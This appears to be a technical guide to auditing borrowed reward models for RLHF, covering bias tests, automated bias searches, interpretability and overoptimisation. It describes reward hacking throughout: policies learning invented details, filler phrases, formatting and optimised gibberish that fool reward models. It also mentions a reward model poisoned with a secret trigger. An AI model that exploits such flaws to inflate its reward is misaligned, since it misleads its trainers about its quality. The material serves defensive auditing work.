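| Irrelevant identity | 150 questions with two answers each; only the tenant's race, sex or religion changes | The preferred answer changes |
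| Relevant identity | 50 questions where the detail matters, such as a pregnant tenant asking about mould | A generic answer beats one that uses the detail |
| Dialect | 150 questions in tenants' own words, each with a mainstream version by the same tenant; the answers stay the same | The better answer wins less often |
| Contested values | 100 dilemmas with two good answers | The reward model's preferences differ from the tenants' |
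| Politics | 100 pairs of opposing arguments about housing policy | One side wins far more often |

Deciding when identity is relevant takes judgement. Demir and colleagues used three labels: the answer should stay the same, the answer should change, or either is acceptable. They gave the third label to 466 of their 2,582 prompt pairs. People from the city should check these labels, and the auditor should leave disputed questions out of the first two parts.

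For irrelevant identity, the auditor should compare differences between answers, not raw scores. With prompts *x* and *x*′ and answers *a* and *b*:

$$\text{shift} = \bigl[r(x,a)-r(x,b)\bigr] - \bigl[r(x',a)-r(x',b)\bigr]$$

Here is an invented example about a landlord who refuses to make repairs:

| Prompt | Advises a polite letter | Cites the law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a Black tenant | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
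| From a white tenant | 3.4 | 3.5 | −0.1 |

Both answers score higher when the tenant is white, but the shift of 0.6 is the problem because it would teach the policy to suggest a letter to Black tenants and legal action to white ones. For comparison, the auditor should also measure the shift from changing a neutral detail, such as the floor the tenant lives on.

For contested values, tenants from each group should rate the same answers without seeing the reward model's scores. Matching the tenants' views may not be enough. If 60% of tenants prefer one answer, an accurate reward model will score it higher, and strong optimisation can lead the policy to give that answer almost every time. A city that wants its assistant to present both sides needs to include answers that do so in the test and check that the reward model scores them highest.

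A set this small can detect only large problems. An auditor needs roughly 350 independent judgements from each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point gap in agreement between them. Detecting a five-point gap, which is typical of the ethnicity results from PRISM, takes about 1,500 from each group.

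## Searching for preferences that nobody listed

An auditor can use paired answers to measure only features that somebody has already named. The auditor can test length, confidence and dialect and still miss a preference for extra spaces between words, because hardly anyone would think to check for that. Several groups have therefore tried to automatically generate a list of features to test from the reward model's scores, training data or internal state.

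### An automated search

In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang and colleagues had language models propose the features. The search needs only answers and scores, so a team could run it through a paid interface. It treats one topic at a time:

1. **Sample.** A language model writes user prompts on the topic. Six open models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, answer them, and the reward model scores the answers.
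2. **Propose.** Another language model reads several answers to one prompt, sorted by score, and suggests features that separate the top from the bottom. The researchers didn't mention reward models in its instructions, to stop it from simply naming well-known biases. They also reversed the scores, so that the reward model's favourites looked like the worst answers, which should prompt suggestions that sound undesirable. After merging near-duplicates, they kept 64 candidates.
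3. **Measure.** GPT-5 mini adds each feature to existing answers. The search records the bias strength (the average change in score) and how often a trusted judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the version with the feature.
4. **Select.** The search favours candidates that combine a high reward with a low opinion from the judge, especially those that no other candidate beats on both counts.
5. **Vary and repeat.** A language model writes four variations of each survivor, and the measuring and selecting start again, for five rounds in total.
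6. **Validate.** The last ten candidates face new prompts and three rewriting models. A feature passes if the reward model favours it, the judge disfavours it, and both results survive a Bonferroni correction.

Finally, a person removes duplicates and anything that users wouldn't mind.

Wang and colleagues ran the search on Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model that the Apertus team borrowed, with 20 topics ranging from Python debugging to the meaning of dreams. Seven of the topics produced 17 candidates in total. They then tested these candidates on prompts that the search had not used, and required each effect to appear with at least two of the three rewriting models. Ten of the 17 had a significant effect on both the reward model and the judge. The ranges below cover the three rewriting models.

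| Topic | Feature | Gain in reward | Judge prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political opinions | Triple spaces between words | 1.00 to 1.27 | 2% |
| Made-up events | Uncited quotation from a named official or agency | 1.10 to 1.29 | 8% to 18% |
| The chatbot's consciousness | Claim to learn continuously | 0.57 to 0.95 | 11% to 12% |
| The chatbot's consciousness | Definitions in brackets after technical terms | 1.47 to 2.16 | 26% to 39% |
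| Conspiracy theories | Suggestion to see a mental health professional if distressed | 2.46 to 3.20 | 17% to 26% |
| Unethical requests | Checklist for reporting the behaviour | 0.58 to 2.07 | 12% to 33% |

Seven candidates that had passed validation failed the final test. Four of them had no reliable effect on the reward, and three of those four had a large effect only when GPT-5 mini did the rewriting. For example, long bullet points in answers about TikTok added 6.37 points in GPT-5 mini's rewrites but 0.27 and 0.99 in the other two sets. GPT-5 mini was the only rewriter used during the search, so the repeated selection probably favoured features that happened to score well in its rewrites.

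Two of the ten successes have a similar weakness, because only GPT-5 mini's versions both raised the reward and made the answer worse in the judge's assessment. One feature was describing the mistakes that get people caught, in answers to unethical requests. The other was encouraging believers in a conspiracy theory to gather evidence. Both still counted as successes because each effect had to appear with two rewriting models, but not necessarily the same two. For the other eight features, at least two rewriting models produced both effects.

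### Extra spaces and invented details

The preference for triple spaces began with a typo in one sampled answer. The search then developed it over several rounds:

| Feature | Effect on reward | Judge prefers it |
|---|---|---|
| Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

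The reward model penalised the first two features, so a search that kept only what it rewarded would have stopped there. These features survived because each round discards only a limited share of the candidates, and the judge rated them very poorly. Reading the samples more carefully would not have revealed triple spaces, since none of the sampled answers had them. The figures in this table come from small batches of prompts, so the larger final test gives a better estimate.

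The preference also depends on the topic. When Wang and colleagues tried triple spaces on all 20 topics, the effect ranged from +2.37 for conspiracy theories to −3.68 for workplace emails, and was clearly positive in eleven topics and clearly negative in seven. The average was only 0.07, so an auditor who tested an even mixture of the topics would have found almost no effect. Lists showed a milder version of the same problem. On 512 varied prompts, the model favoured only bold text among the seven kinds of formatting tested, but it also strongly favoured lists on requests for how-to guides. An auditor should therefore run the search separately on each main type of prompt in the planned training set.

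In the second example, the search found that when a question asks about an event that never happened, the reward model gives higher rewards to answers that offer an unsourced quotation from a named official as evidence. In one pair, the original answer said it couldn't verify whether an update to a video game had enabled a feature, and the rewrite added an invented statement from the game's developer. The researchers suspected a broader preference, so before looking at the test results they wrote their own description, covering any specific, false but believable detail about the event. Adding such a detail raised the reward by 2.52 points, about twice the effect of the quotation, while the judge preferred the invented version only 15.6% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 2.52 corresponds to a predicted 93% chance that a rater would choose the invented version.

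A description can therefore be accurate and still name only part of the cause, and this may be true of other features in the list. Many of the original answers in the paper's examples are bare refusals such as "I can't help with that", and the rewrites add a sentence about mental health, reporting the behaviour or getting caught. Perhaps the reward model favours almost any addition to a bare refusal. An auditor could test this by adding a neutral sentence of the same length instead and measuring how much of the effect remains.

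### Dependence on the judge

The judge's choices determine which preferences the search reports. Ending a programming answer with "Hope this helps!" raised the reward by about 0.9 points with all three rewriting models, one of the most consistent effects in the study. The judge chose each version half the time, so the phrase did not count as a bias. The phrase is harmless in a single answer, but a policy could learn to add it to every answer, as the story-writing policy did with "galactic". An auditor should keep a separate list of features that raise the reward without affecting the judge's choices, especially if they are easy to add.

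A judge can also object to something that users want. Some teams would want a distressed user directed to a professional, although Claude usually preferred the answer without that advice. Wang and colleagues expect the choice of judge to matter little as long as it is capable and broadly shares human values. That seems reasonable for triple spaces, but less so for advice about mental health. The opposite error is harder to notice, because the search discards any bias that the judge shares with the reward model. The judge's fees make up most of the cost of the search, so replacing the judge with people throughout would be expensive. It would be cheaper to ask users about the final candidates and a sample of those that only the judge rejected.

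### Planted biases and a flat search

To estimate how much the search misses, Wang and colleagues planted biases in an ordinary reward model. They added a bonus whenever an answer contained a chosen feature (an opening such as "Sure", section headings, or a list). They replaced the judge with a second copy that had a penalty instead of the bonus. They also added random noise to the scores, then checked whether the proposing step identified the planted feature.

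The step often worked, even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. This is only partly reassuring, because if the step works when the scores contain almost no information, the language model must partly be describing whatever it sees in the answers. The three planted features are also among the easiest to guess. Success depended heavily on how common the feature was, and was highest when many answers had it and many didn't. Each condition had only ten trials, so even a perfect result would be compatible with a true success rate of 72%.

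Since the proposing step can't name what the samples don't contain, the later variations matter. The researchers compared three ways of spending the same budget of 320 candidates: five rounds, three rounds, or a flat search that tests all the candidates at once. They scored each by adding up the strengths of the biases it found, with a discount for similar ones:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i R_i\,(1 - s_i)$$

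Here *R* is a bias's strength and *s* is the similarity of its description to the closest stronger bias on the list. Two biases with strengths of 2.0 and 1.0 and a similarity of 0.8 would score 2.0 + 1.0 × 0.2, or 2.2. The search with five rounds did best and the flat search did worst. But the team ran each version only once, and only six topics produced any biases, so the ranking could change with another run.

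### Explaining single decisions

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to explain why a particular reward model scored one answer above another. The language model reads the prompt and both answers, then writes short statements such as "Directly answers the question before providing additional context."

The training uses the reward model to check the statements. A rewriting model adds the described behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower that score. Statements that pass both checks become the chosen examples for DPO, and the rest become the rejected ones. Like the automated search, this method requires no access to the reward model beyond its scores. It does require thousands of rewritten answers and a graphics processor, though the training itself takes only about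 three and a half hours with a small explainer.

On 300 new pairs for each of three reward models, between 38% and 48% of the trained explainers' statements passed both checks, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o without special training. More than half failed at least one check, even though a change of any size in the right direction counts as a pass. A rewrite can also change more than the statement describes. In one example, the question was why cattle can fly, and the original answer was confused about whether they have wings. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start raised the score from 0.30 to 3.03. The researchers counted this as a reward for answering directly, but the new opening also made the answer more correct.

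To look for biases, He and colleagues took 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B. They kept an explanation only if the reward model had disagreed with the human preference and the explanation had passed both checks. A language model then grouped the results into six suspected biases:

- padding
- formal or technical wording
- restating the user's situation
- mentioning related uses that nobody asked about
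- more forceful wording
- precise-looking estimates of uncertainty

Most auditors already list padding and forceful wording. The others are more specific than the usual categories, and the last is another reason to test stated confidence levels as well as hedging phrases.

With so few pairs, these are only possible biases that still need testing. The best evidence that they are real comes from retraining. The team fine-tuned RM-Mistral-7B on pairs in which the rejected answer contained one of the six features, and its accuracy on RewardHackBench rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain didn't depend on having found the right features. For the Skywork model in the study, the two kinds of data led to results only 0.4 points apart.

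### Tracing preferences to the training data

A borrower who has the training data can ask which of its features the reward model learnt to reward. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, did this for a DeBERTa reward model from OpenAssistant and Anthropic's public dataset of 160,800 preference pairs. GPT-4 Turbo labelled each text for 19 features. Two of them, helpfulness and harmlessness, were what the dataset was meant to teach, and the other 17, such as eloquence and positive tone, might have come along by accident. The team then fitted a regression:

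$$r = \alpha_{\text{prompt}} + \sum_f \beta_f\,x_f + \text{error}$$

Here *x* is 1 if the text has feature *f* and 0 if it doesn't. The term α accounts for differences between prompts. The paper calls β the feature imprint, and it estimates how many points the feature adds when the other labelled features stay the same.

The method is most informative when an earlier version of the reward model is also available. OpenAssistant had published a version that had not yet been trained on Anthropic's data. Between that version and the later one, the imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, and the imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The later model's scores alone would show a preference for eloquent answers. Comparing the two versions also shows that the preference was already there and that Anthropic's data weakened it, which is useful to a team planning to retrain the model.

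The later model still gave the rejected answer a higher score in 26% of the pairs, although it had trained on this dataset. In 8% of all pairs, it got the order wrong where the earlier version had got it right. Some of these failures may come from flaws in the dataset. Where GPT-4 Turbo had a preference, it agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that both versions ranked correctly, but on only 34% of those that both ranked wrongly. Revel and colleagues conclude that ambiguous pairs explain part of the problem. GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model could also have made the same mistakes where the human raters were right.

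Unlabelled features can distort the regression, as they can any comparison of existing answers. The researchers also rewrote 1% of the dataset in a different tone, which is closer to a paired test. Agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%, and of the five features they tracked, only positive tone clearly affected whether a pair flipped. But the 19 features are fixed in advance, so SEAL can't find a preference that nobody listed, though it can trace a listed one to its source. It also doesn't work for Skywork's second generation, because the training data is secret.

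### Looking inside the model

An auditor with the weights can examine what the reward model computes on the way to a score. At each layer, the model represents the text as thousands of numbers, and any one of them usually reflects many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-expresses this internal state, *h*, as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary:

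$$z = \max(0,\,W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d z + b_d$$

Training pushes the reconstruction *ĥ* to be close to *h* while keeping nearly all entries of *z* at zero. The auditor reads texts that strongly activate one entry, guesses what the entry represents, then sets it to zero and sees how the reward changes.

Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, used autoencoders to study a reward model built on GPT-J, an early open language model. They found features that lowered the score for web addresses and for "I don't know", and others that raised it for "Thank you. No problem!" and for telling users that they were right. Setting these features to zero usually accounted for only part of the difference in reward. A reader asked in the comments whether looking at high-scoring answers would have revealed the same preferences. Riggs had not made that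 comparison, and thought the method in its current form was unlikely to find unknown biases across a large dataset. Wang and colleagues also looked for undesirable features with autoencoders, but had less success than with their search.

Later work has been more convincing about known problems. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used autoencoders that others had trained on the base model Llama 3.1 8B, which saves a borrower most of the work. They compared 500 answers with and without Markdown formatting and looked for entries that were consistently more active with it. Most were in layers 1 to 3, and one responded to the double asterisks that mark bold text. Setting ten such entries to zero raised accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench by an average of 7.3 points across six Llama-based reward models, but lowered it by 5.1 points on the easy part, where formatting had helped. Entries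 found in Skywork's model also affected the other five, so the reward models seem to share a representation of formatting inherited from Llama but rely on it to different degrees. A test based on scores alone could have detected the preference for formatting but not where it came from.

Ready-made autoencoders reproduced the reward models' internal states well only in layers 0 to 9. Later layers differ more from the base model's, probably because reward-model training changed them, so the autoencoder could miss a preference that this training introduced. Even in layers 0 to 9, passing the state through the autoencoder without removing anything changed the reward by 0.65 to 1.14 points, about as much as the triple spaces did. An auditor should therefore compare scores with an entry removed against scores from the unmodified reconstruction, not against the original scores.

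*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) used autoencoders trained on the reward models themselves. The researchers reworded both answers in a pair, keeping the meaning, until the reward model reversed its preference, then trained a classifier to tell these pairs from unaltered ones. For Skywork's V2 Llama model, on Anthropic's data, the classifier was 94.6% accurate using the autoencoder's features and 50.9% accurate, no better than guessing, using the raw internal state. For a reward model deliberately poisoned with a secret trigger word, which ordinary accuracy tests miss, it recognised pairs containing the trigger with 92.7% accuracy using the features and 54.3% using the raw state.

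But the classifier had trained on labelled examples of the trigger, which an auditor who suspects tampering doesn't have. It may also have learnt to recognise the style of GPT-4o, which wrote the rewordings, instead of whatever changed the reward model's output. The result shows that the internal state contains traces of the problem, but finding them without knowing what to look for is harder.

Two related projects are less useful for auditing a third-party reward model. *SAFER* (2025) identifies safety-related features and uses them to choose which preference pairs to corrupt or clean. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds an autoencoder into a new reward model so that each score can be traced to a few features. This requires training a new model instead of auditing an existing one.

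### What a null result permits an auditor to say

A search that finds no biases can be weak evidence that there are none. In the Skywork results, the search found no biases in questions about moral dilemmas or medical advice, yet when the researchers later tried triple spaces on those topics, the reward model favoured them by 1.30 and 1.09 points. Wang and colleagues argue that their search is unlikely to have missed any obvious and pervasive bias. That may be true of features that are common in ordinary answers, but the preference for triple spaces was clear in eleven topics and the search found it in only one.

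Testing can also miss small preferences that the search has proposed. With 240 pairs, the margin of error in the triple-space tests was typically about 0.3 points, so a feature would need to add roughly 0.5 points to the reward model's score to have an 80% chance of passing a one-sided test corrected for ten candidates.

An auditor writing a defensible report would name the topics, the source of the answers, the number of candidate features and the judge. The auditor might write: "On prompts about housing repairs, we tested 320 candidate features on answers from our own policy. We found none that detectably raised the reward and that our judge rated unfavorably. We would probably have missed effects below 0.5 points." The auditor could not claim that the reward model has no unlisted biases.

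The auditor can strengthen the claim by planting biases and checking whether the search finds them. Wang and colleagues also planted biases, but the auditor should run the whole search and choose features that are harder to guess. If the search recovers all of 20 planted biases, the auditor can be 95% confident that it finds at least 86% of biases of that kind and strength. Some of the planted features should be rare in the policy's answers, because the proposing step did worst on rare features. This test doesn't cover a secret trigger word, which would almost never appear in a sampled answer or a variation of one. A search that finds nothing is therefore not evidence that nobody has tampered with the model.

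## Optimising against the reward model on purpose

The tests so far use answers that already exist, but reinforcement learning can lead the policy to produce kinds of text that no test set contains. A flaw that affects one answer in a million barely changes a test result, yet training can make that kind of answer common. An auditor therefore has to search for high-scoring answers and check why they scored well. Searching directly for bad answers with high scores takes the fewest resources, followed by best-of-N and then a short training run.

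### Bad answers with high scores

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, tested the two Skywork reward models that the Apertus and Amazon teams used. They trained a language model to maximise the score, with a set-up that moved its output outside ordinary language. The table shows average scores on 100 prompts. Scores are comparable only within a column.

| Text | Skywork V2 Llama-8B | Skywork V2 Qwen-8B |
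|---|---|---|
| Answers from GPT-5 | 17.5 | 8.1 |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | −7.9 |
| Optimised nonsense, first version | 33.6 | 16.9 |
| Optimised nonsense, second version | 43.8 | 14.8 |

An auditor who tested only random nonsense would have passed both reward models, because they score it far below real answers. Even the attacking model's output averaged −18.2 on the Llama-based reward model before training, in the version that later reached 43.8. By the end of training, all 800 of its outputs scored higher than GPT-5's answers to the same prompts.

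The flaw can also depend on the answer's length. In the other version of the attack on the Llama-based model, the first 1,792 tokens of the nonsense scored about 7 on average, while the full 2,048 tokens scored above 30. This is another reason to test answers at the policy's maximum length.

Ordinary training is unlikely to end in this kind of gibberish, because the policy starts out writing fluent text and most teams penalise it for moving far from that starting point. The attack had no such penalty. Its result shows that the reward model itself won't correct a policy that does drift away from fluent text.

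Fluent bad answers are a more realistic danger. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) presents Adv-RM, which trains a language model to write answers that the target reward model scores highly and another reward model scores poorly. In more than 80% of attempts against three large reward models, including Nemotron-4-340B, the target gave the higher score to an answer that human or AI judges considered worse. Some of these answers had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle.

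The team also ran a simulation in which a 70-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human judgement. For each of 128 test prompts, Adv-RM found an answer that the target scored above average and the larger model scored near the bottom. A policy trained normally, but for three times as long as was best for quality, produced such answers only 1.3% of the time. So an attack's success rate can greatly overstate how often a policy will run into a flaw by itself. An attack can also miss flaws, because it relies on the second reward model to recognise bad answers. ArmoRM would be a poor choice of second model for attacking Skywork's first models, because most of their training labels came from it.

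Adv-RM and REFORM both use the misscored answers they find to improve the reward model. For Adv-RM, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs per round, with the misleading answer marked as rejected, and retrained from scratch. After two rounds their search stopped working, and policies could train for three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared. The failed search shows resistance only to that search, which covers only readable text. REFORM, from *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025), uses the reward model's own scores to guide the search, then fine-tunes on the results. In tests with Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, it produced more robust reward models on average than ordinary training. REFORM found more failures than simpler methods among preferred answers, but only about as many among rejected ones. Failures among rejected answers matter more for reward hacking,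 which exploits bad answers that score too high.

An automated search like Adv-RM's trains a policy, so it can cost as much as a trial run. A team on a small budget can start with the 5,000 answers it scored when testing the reward model's fit, and read the highest-scoring answer to each of 100 prompts. Sorting the answers by how much two reward models disagree may not help. In the simulation, disagreement had almost no correlation with quality on ordinary answers (−0.05), but a strong one on Adv-RM's answers (−0.70). The two reward models differed only in the random order of their training data, so disagreement between models from separate developers might be more informative. Still, the result suggests treating only extreme disagreement as a warning sign.

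### Best-of-N as a controlled push

Best-of-N lets an auditor increase the pressure in known steps. The usual measure of pressure is the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \text{average of } \log\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}$$

The average is over answers that the optimised policy generates. It is zero if the policy has not changed, and it is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural.

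For best-of-N, nobody has to measure the divergence. Let *u* be the share of the policy's answers that score below a given answer. Picking the best of N multiplies that answer's probability by *Nu*^(*N*−1), which reaches N for the very best answer. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected answers gives

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

This is exact if no two answers tie, and an upper bound if some do.

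| N | log N | (N − 1)/N | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.386 | 0.750 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 2.773 | 0.938 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 4.159 | 0.984 | 3.17 |
| 1,024 | 6.931 | 0.999 | 5.93 |

Going from 16 to 64 answers takes four times as much compute but adds only 1.34 nats of KL divergence, so best-of-N optimises only mildly against the reward model even when N is large.

The auditor can sample 64 answers to each of about 200 prompts and reuse them for every smaller N. For each N, the estimate is the average result of picking the highest-reward answer from every possible group of N answers in the pool. Suppose the pool has four answers whose true qualities, from lowest reward to highest, are 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4. A random answer has an average quality of 0.50. Picking the higher-reward answer from each of the six possible pairs gives an average of 0.58. Groups of three give 0.53, and all four give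 0.40. The reward rises at every step, but quality falls after N = 2 because the highest-reward answer has a quality of only 0.4.

The quality ratings have to come from a source other than the reward model, such as a program that checks answers, a separate AI judge or people. Reading the highest-scoring responses at N = 64 also helps, because they show what the policy would learn first.

A clean result at N = 64 is not enough to approve a reward model for reinforcement learning. In the RewardBench 2 experiments, the Llama-based reward models chose well among 16 answers but worked poorly for training the policy.

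### Good answers that carry a bias

Best-of-N can reveal a problem that paired answers miss. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) trained a policy to write two kinds of answer to certain prompts. The good answers kept mentioning "AI", whatever the subject, and the unhelpful or harmful ones did not.

The team then tested four outside reward models that had never seen this policy's answers. On 1,000 pairs with similar content, all four usually preferred the version without the keyword, so a counterfactual test would have found no bias towards it. In best-of-N sampling, however, all four gave higher average scores to answers that contained the keyword, and it appeared more often as N increased.

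| Reward model | Keyword version wins in paired test | Average score in best-of-N, with keyword | Without keyword |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 Llama-8B | 24.2% | −6.3 | −37.4 |
| SARM-4B | 13.8% | −0.10 | −0.19 |
| URM-8B | 12.9% | 6.4 | −0.1 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 30.3% | 2.4 | 1.4 |

The two tests are consistent. In the paired test, the keyword lowered Skywork's average score by about 4.5 points. Among the policy's own answers, those with the keyword scored 31 points higher despite this penalty because they were much better. The reward model correctly scored the better answers higher, but this still amplified the keyword.

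It is unclear how much this matters for an ordinary policy. The team deliberately gave their policy an extreme gap in quality between answers with and without the keyword, and they leave open whether such a link arises naturally. When they used SARM to pick answers from an ordinary Qwen model, the share containing the keyword fell slightly, from 15.6% at N = 4 to 13.4% at N = 16. But a smaller gap can be enough to raise the share. With a policy whose keyword answers were only slightly better, and a reward model trained on that policy's answers, it rose from 11.0% at N = 1 to 33.2% at N = 16. It didn't rise when there was no difference in quality.

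An auditor should therefore count features in the winning answers at each N, including features that the reward model passed in paired tests. If a feature becomes more common although the reward model doesn't favour it, the likely cause is the policy, and replacing the reward model probably won't help. A better remedy might be to train the policy on some good answers without the feature before reinforcement learning begins. Hahm and colleagues also tried to detect the problem automatically by checking whether a policy's answers to a prompt fall into two clusters, but more than half of the alarms were false.

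### Where quality turns down

Researchers had often seen overoptimisation, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure it carefully. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard of true quality. It labelled 100,000 pairs, and the team trained smaller reward models on most of them, then optimised policies against the smaller models. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true quality followed these curves:

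$$\text{best-of-N: } d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad \text{reinforcement learning: } d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constant α describes how quickly quality rises at first, and β describes how strongly the curve bends down later. Both depend on the reward model and the optimisation method. The team chose the form of the best-of-N curve using data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

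The best-of-N curve peaks at *d* = α/2β. Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.2. The gain is 0.67 at N = 4, 0.99 at N = 16 and 1.15 at N = 64. It peaks at 1.25, at a divergence of 6.25 nats, or N of about 1,400. An auditor who stopped at N = 64 would see only improvement, but the gain rises by 0.32 from N = 4 to 16 and by only 0.16 from 16 to 64, which suggests that a peak is coming. Fitting the curve to such results roughly locates the peak.

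The auditor can't carry that divergence over to reinforcement learning, which uses far more KL than best-of-N for the same improvement. Gao and colleagues found the two methods more alike when they compared them by reward instead. If quality starts to fall in best-of-N after the reward has risen two points, a two-point gain in training is a sensible point at which to start checking quality closely. This is only a guide, because quality peaked somewhat higher with reinforcement learning in their experiments.

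They suggest two reasons why reward and true quality diverge. The simpler one is noise. If a score is true quality plus an independent random error, and both follow bell curves, then selecting for high scores partly selects for lucky errors. If the error variance is one third of the quality variance, each extra point of score brings 0.75 points of quality on average. Noise of this kind slows the gain in quality but never reverses it. The second reason, answers unlike the reward model's training data, probably causes the reversal.

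Larger reward models and more training data delayed the damage. The larger of two policies gained less from optimisation, but its quality peaked at almost the same divergence. The KL penalty worked much like stopping early and didn't improve the best trade-off between quality and divergence. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how far a given amount of preference data lets a team optimise. Under simplified assumptions, they proved that

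$$\text{gain in true quality} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here *K* is the KL divergence, *M* is the number of preference pairs, σ is the spread of true quality, and *p* is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the ceiling. The team then repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter standard, up to 300,000 pairs and N up to 8,192. The best achievable gain rose roughly with the square root of log *M*. A formula with plain log *M* fitted nearly as well in several tests, so the exact form is uncertain, but growth was clearly very slow.

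Nobody knows *p* for a real reward model, so a borrower can't use the formula to decide when to stop. The model that Apertus borrowed learnt from about 340 times as many pairs as Skywork's first dataset contained, but the square root of log *M* in the formula is only 23% higher. A huge pair count is therefore a weak reason to train much longer, though better data may have helped the newer model in other ways.

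### Why extreme scores are a warning

A KL penalty protects a policy only if very high scores are rare enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve.

Suppose that typical scores vary by about one point, but one answer in 10,000 triggers an error and scores 1,000. A policy that writes such answers 1% of the time raises its average reward by about ten points, even if its other answers don't change. The divergence is only 0.036 nats, about a fiftieth of that for best-of-16, so an ordinary penalty would hardly increase. If the faulty answer scored 5 instead of 1,000, the same change would gain only about 0.05 points, and the policy would do better by improving its other answers.

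The researchers proved more generally that when errors are heavy-tailed, some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward with almost no divergence from the starting policy, yet have no better true quality. If errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the divergence penalty can raise true quality without limit. The independence condition probably fails in practice, because a reward model's mistakes tend to concentrate in certain kinds of answer. Light tails are therefore reassuring about the heavy-tailed failure, but not about errors that depend on true quality.

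Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in two older reward models. Starling-7B's scores for 16,000 answers from a Llama model looked roughly like a bell curve. Kwa and colleagues also searched for text that Starling would score highly. The best result was so improbable for Llama that a policy writing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence from Llama of more than 13 nats, and its average score would rise by only about 0.02 points. Skywork's high-scoring gibberish may be similarly improbable for a normal policy, in which case a KL penalty would guard against it well, but nobody seems to have measured this.

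To check a third-party reward model, an auditor can score 10,000 of the policy's answers, subtract the average for each prompt, and divide by the standard deviation. If the results followed a bell curve, the highest would be just under 4. A result of 15 would be alarming, and the auditor should read that answer before doing anything else. Kwa and colleagues also used the Hill estimator, a standard measure of how quickly extreme values become rarer. The estimate depends on where zero is, which is arbitrary for reward scores, so the auditor should check whether the result holds after adding a constant to every score. Neither check can find an error that occurs once in a million answers.

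### Setting up a trial run

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, show how badly a run can go while the reward looks healthy. They trained a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters using PPO and saved a checkpoint after each tenth of the data. At each checkpoint, they recorded the reward and had DeepSeek-V3 compare the policy's answers with the starting model's. The reward kept rising while the win rate fell. By the end, the trained policy won only 0.4% of comparisons with the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.

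Raising the KL penalty from 0.01 to 0.1, or capping the reward, lowered the reward and improved the win rate. When the team squeezed the reward into a range from 0 to 1, quality was still high around the time the reward levelled off, so they could use the plateau as a signal to stop. This would not have worked with raw scores, because the reward was still climbing as quality collapsed.

A useful trial copies the planned run as closely as possible, including its prompts, penalty and answer length. It also needs a measure of quality that is not used in training. Where possible, it is best to check answers with a program. For the rest, the team needs a second judge with a different base model and different training data, and people should check some of its decisions. If the judge also favours headings, its scores can rise with the reward model's even when the answers are no better.

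| What to log at each checkpoint | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Average reward and divergence from the starting policy | A sudden jump in either |
| Win rate from the second judge, and accuracy on checkable questions | A fall while the reward rises |
| Length, formatting, hedging and agreement with the user | A steady drift towards a bias found earlier |
| Words and phrases that have become more common | One phrase in most answers, like "galactic" in the story-writing run |
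| The ten highest-scoring answers | A reader finds them bad |
| Disagreement with a second reward model | Far larger than on the starting policy's answers |

Here is an invented trial for the company that wants an assistant to answer employees' questions in short, plain text. The second judge compares each checkpoint with the starting policy on 400 prompts not used in the run, and a program checks the answers to 500 factual questions. The "implied" column shows the win rate that the Bradley–Terry formula predicts from the rise in reward.

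| Step | Rise in reward | Implied win rate | Judge's win rate | Factual accuracy | Answers with headings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 71% | 12% |
| 50 | 0.6 | 65% | 56% | 72% | 18% |
| 100 | 1.1 | 75% | 61% | 73% | 31% |
| 150 | 1.5 | 82% | 62% | 72% | 55% |
| 200 | 1.9 | 87% | 57% | 69% | 83% |
| 250 | 2.2 | 90% | 49% | 64% | 96% |

The judge's win rate peaks around step 150. By step 200 it has dropped five points, which could be chance, because the margin of error on the difference between two checkpoints is about seven points. By step 250 it has dropped 13 points, and accuracy has fallen too.

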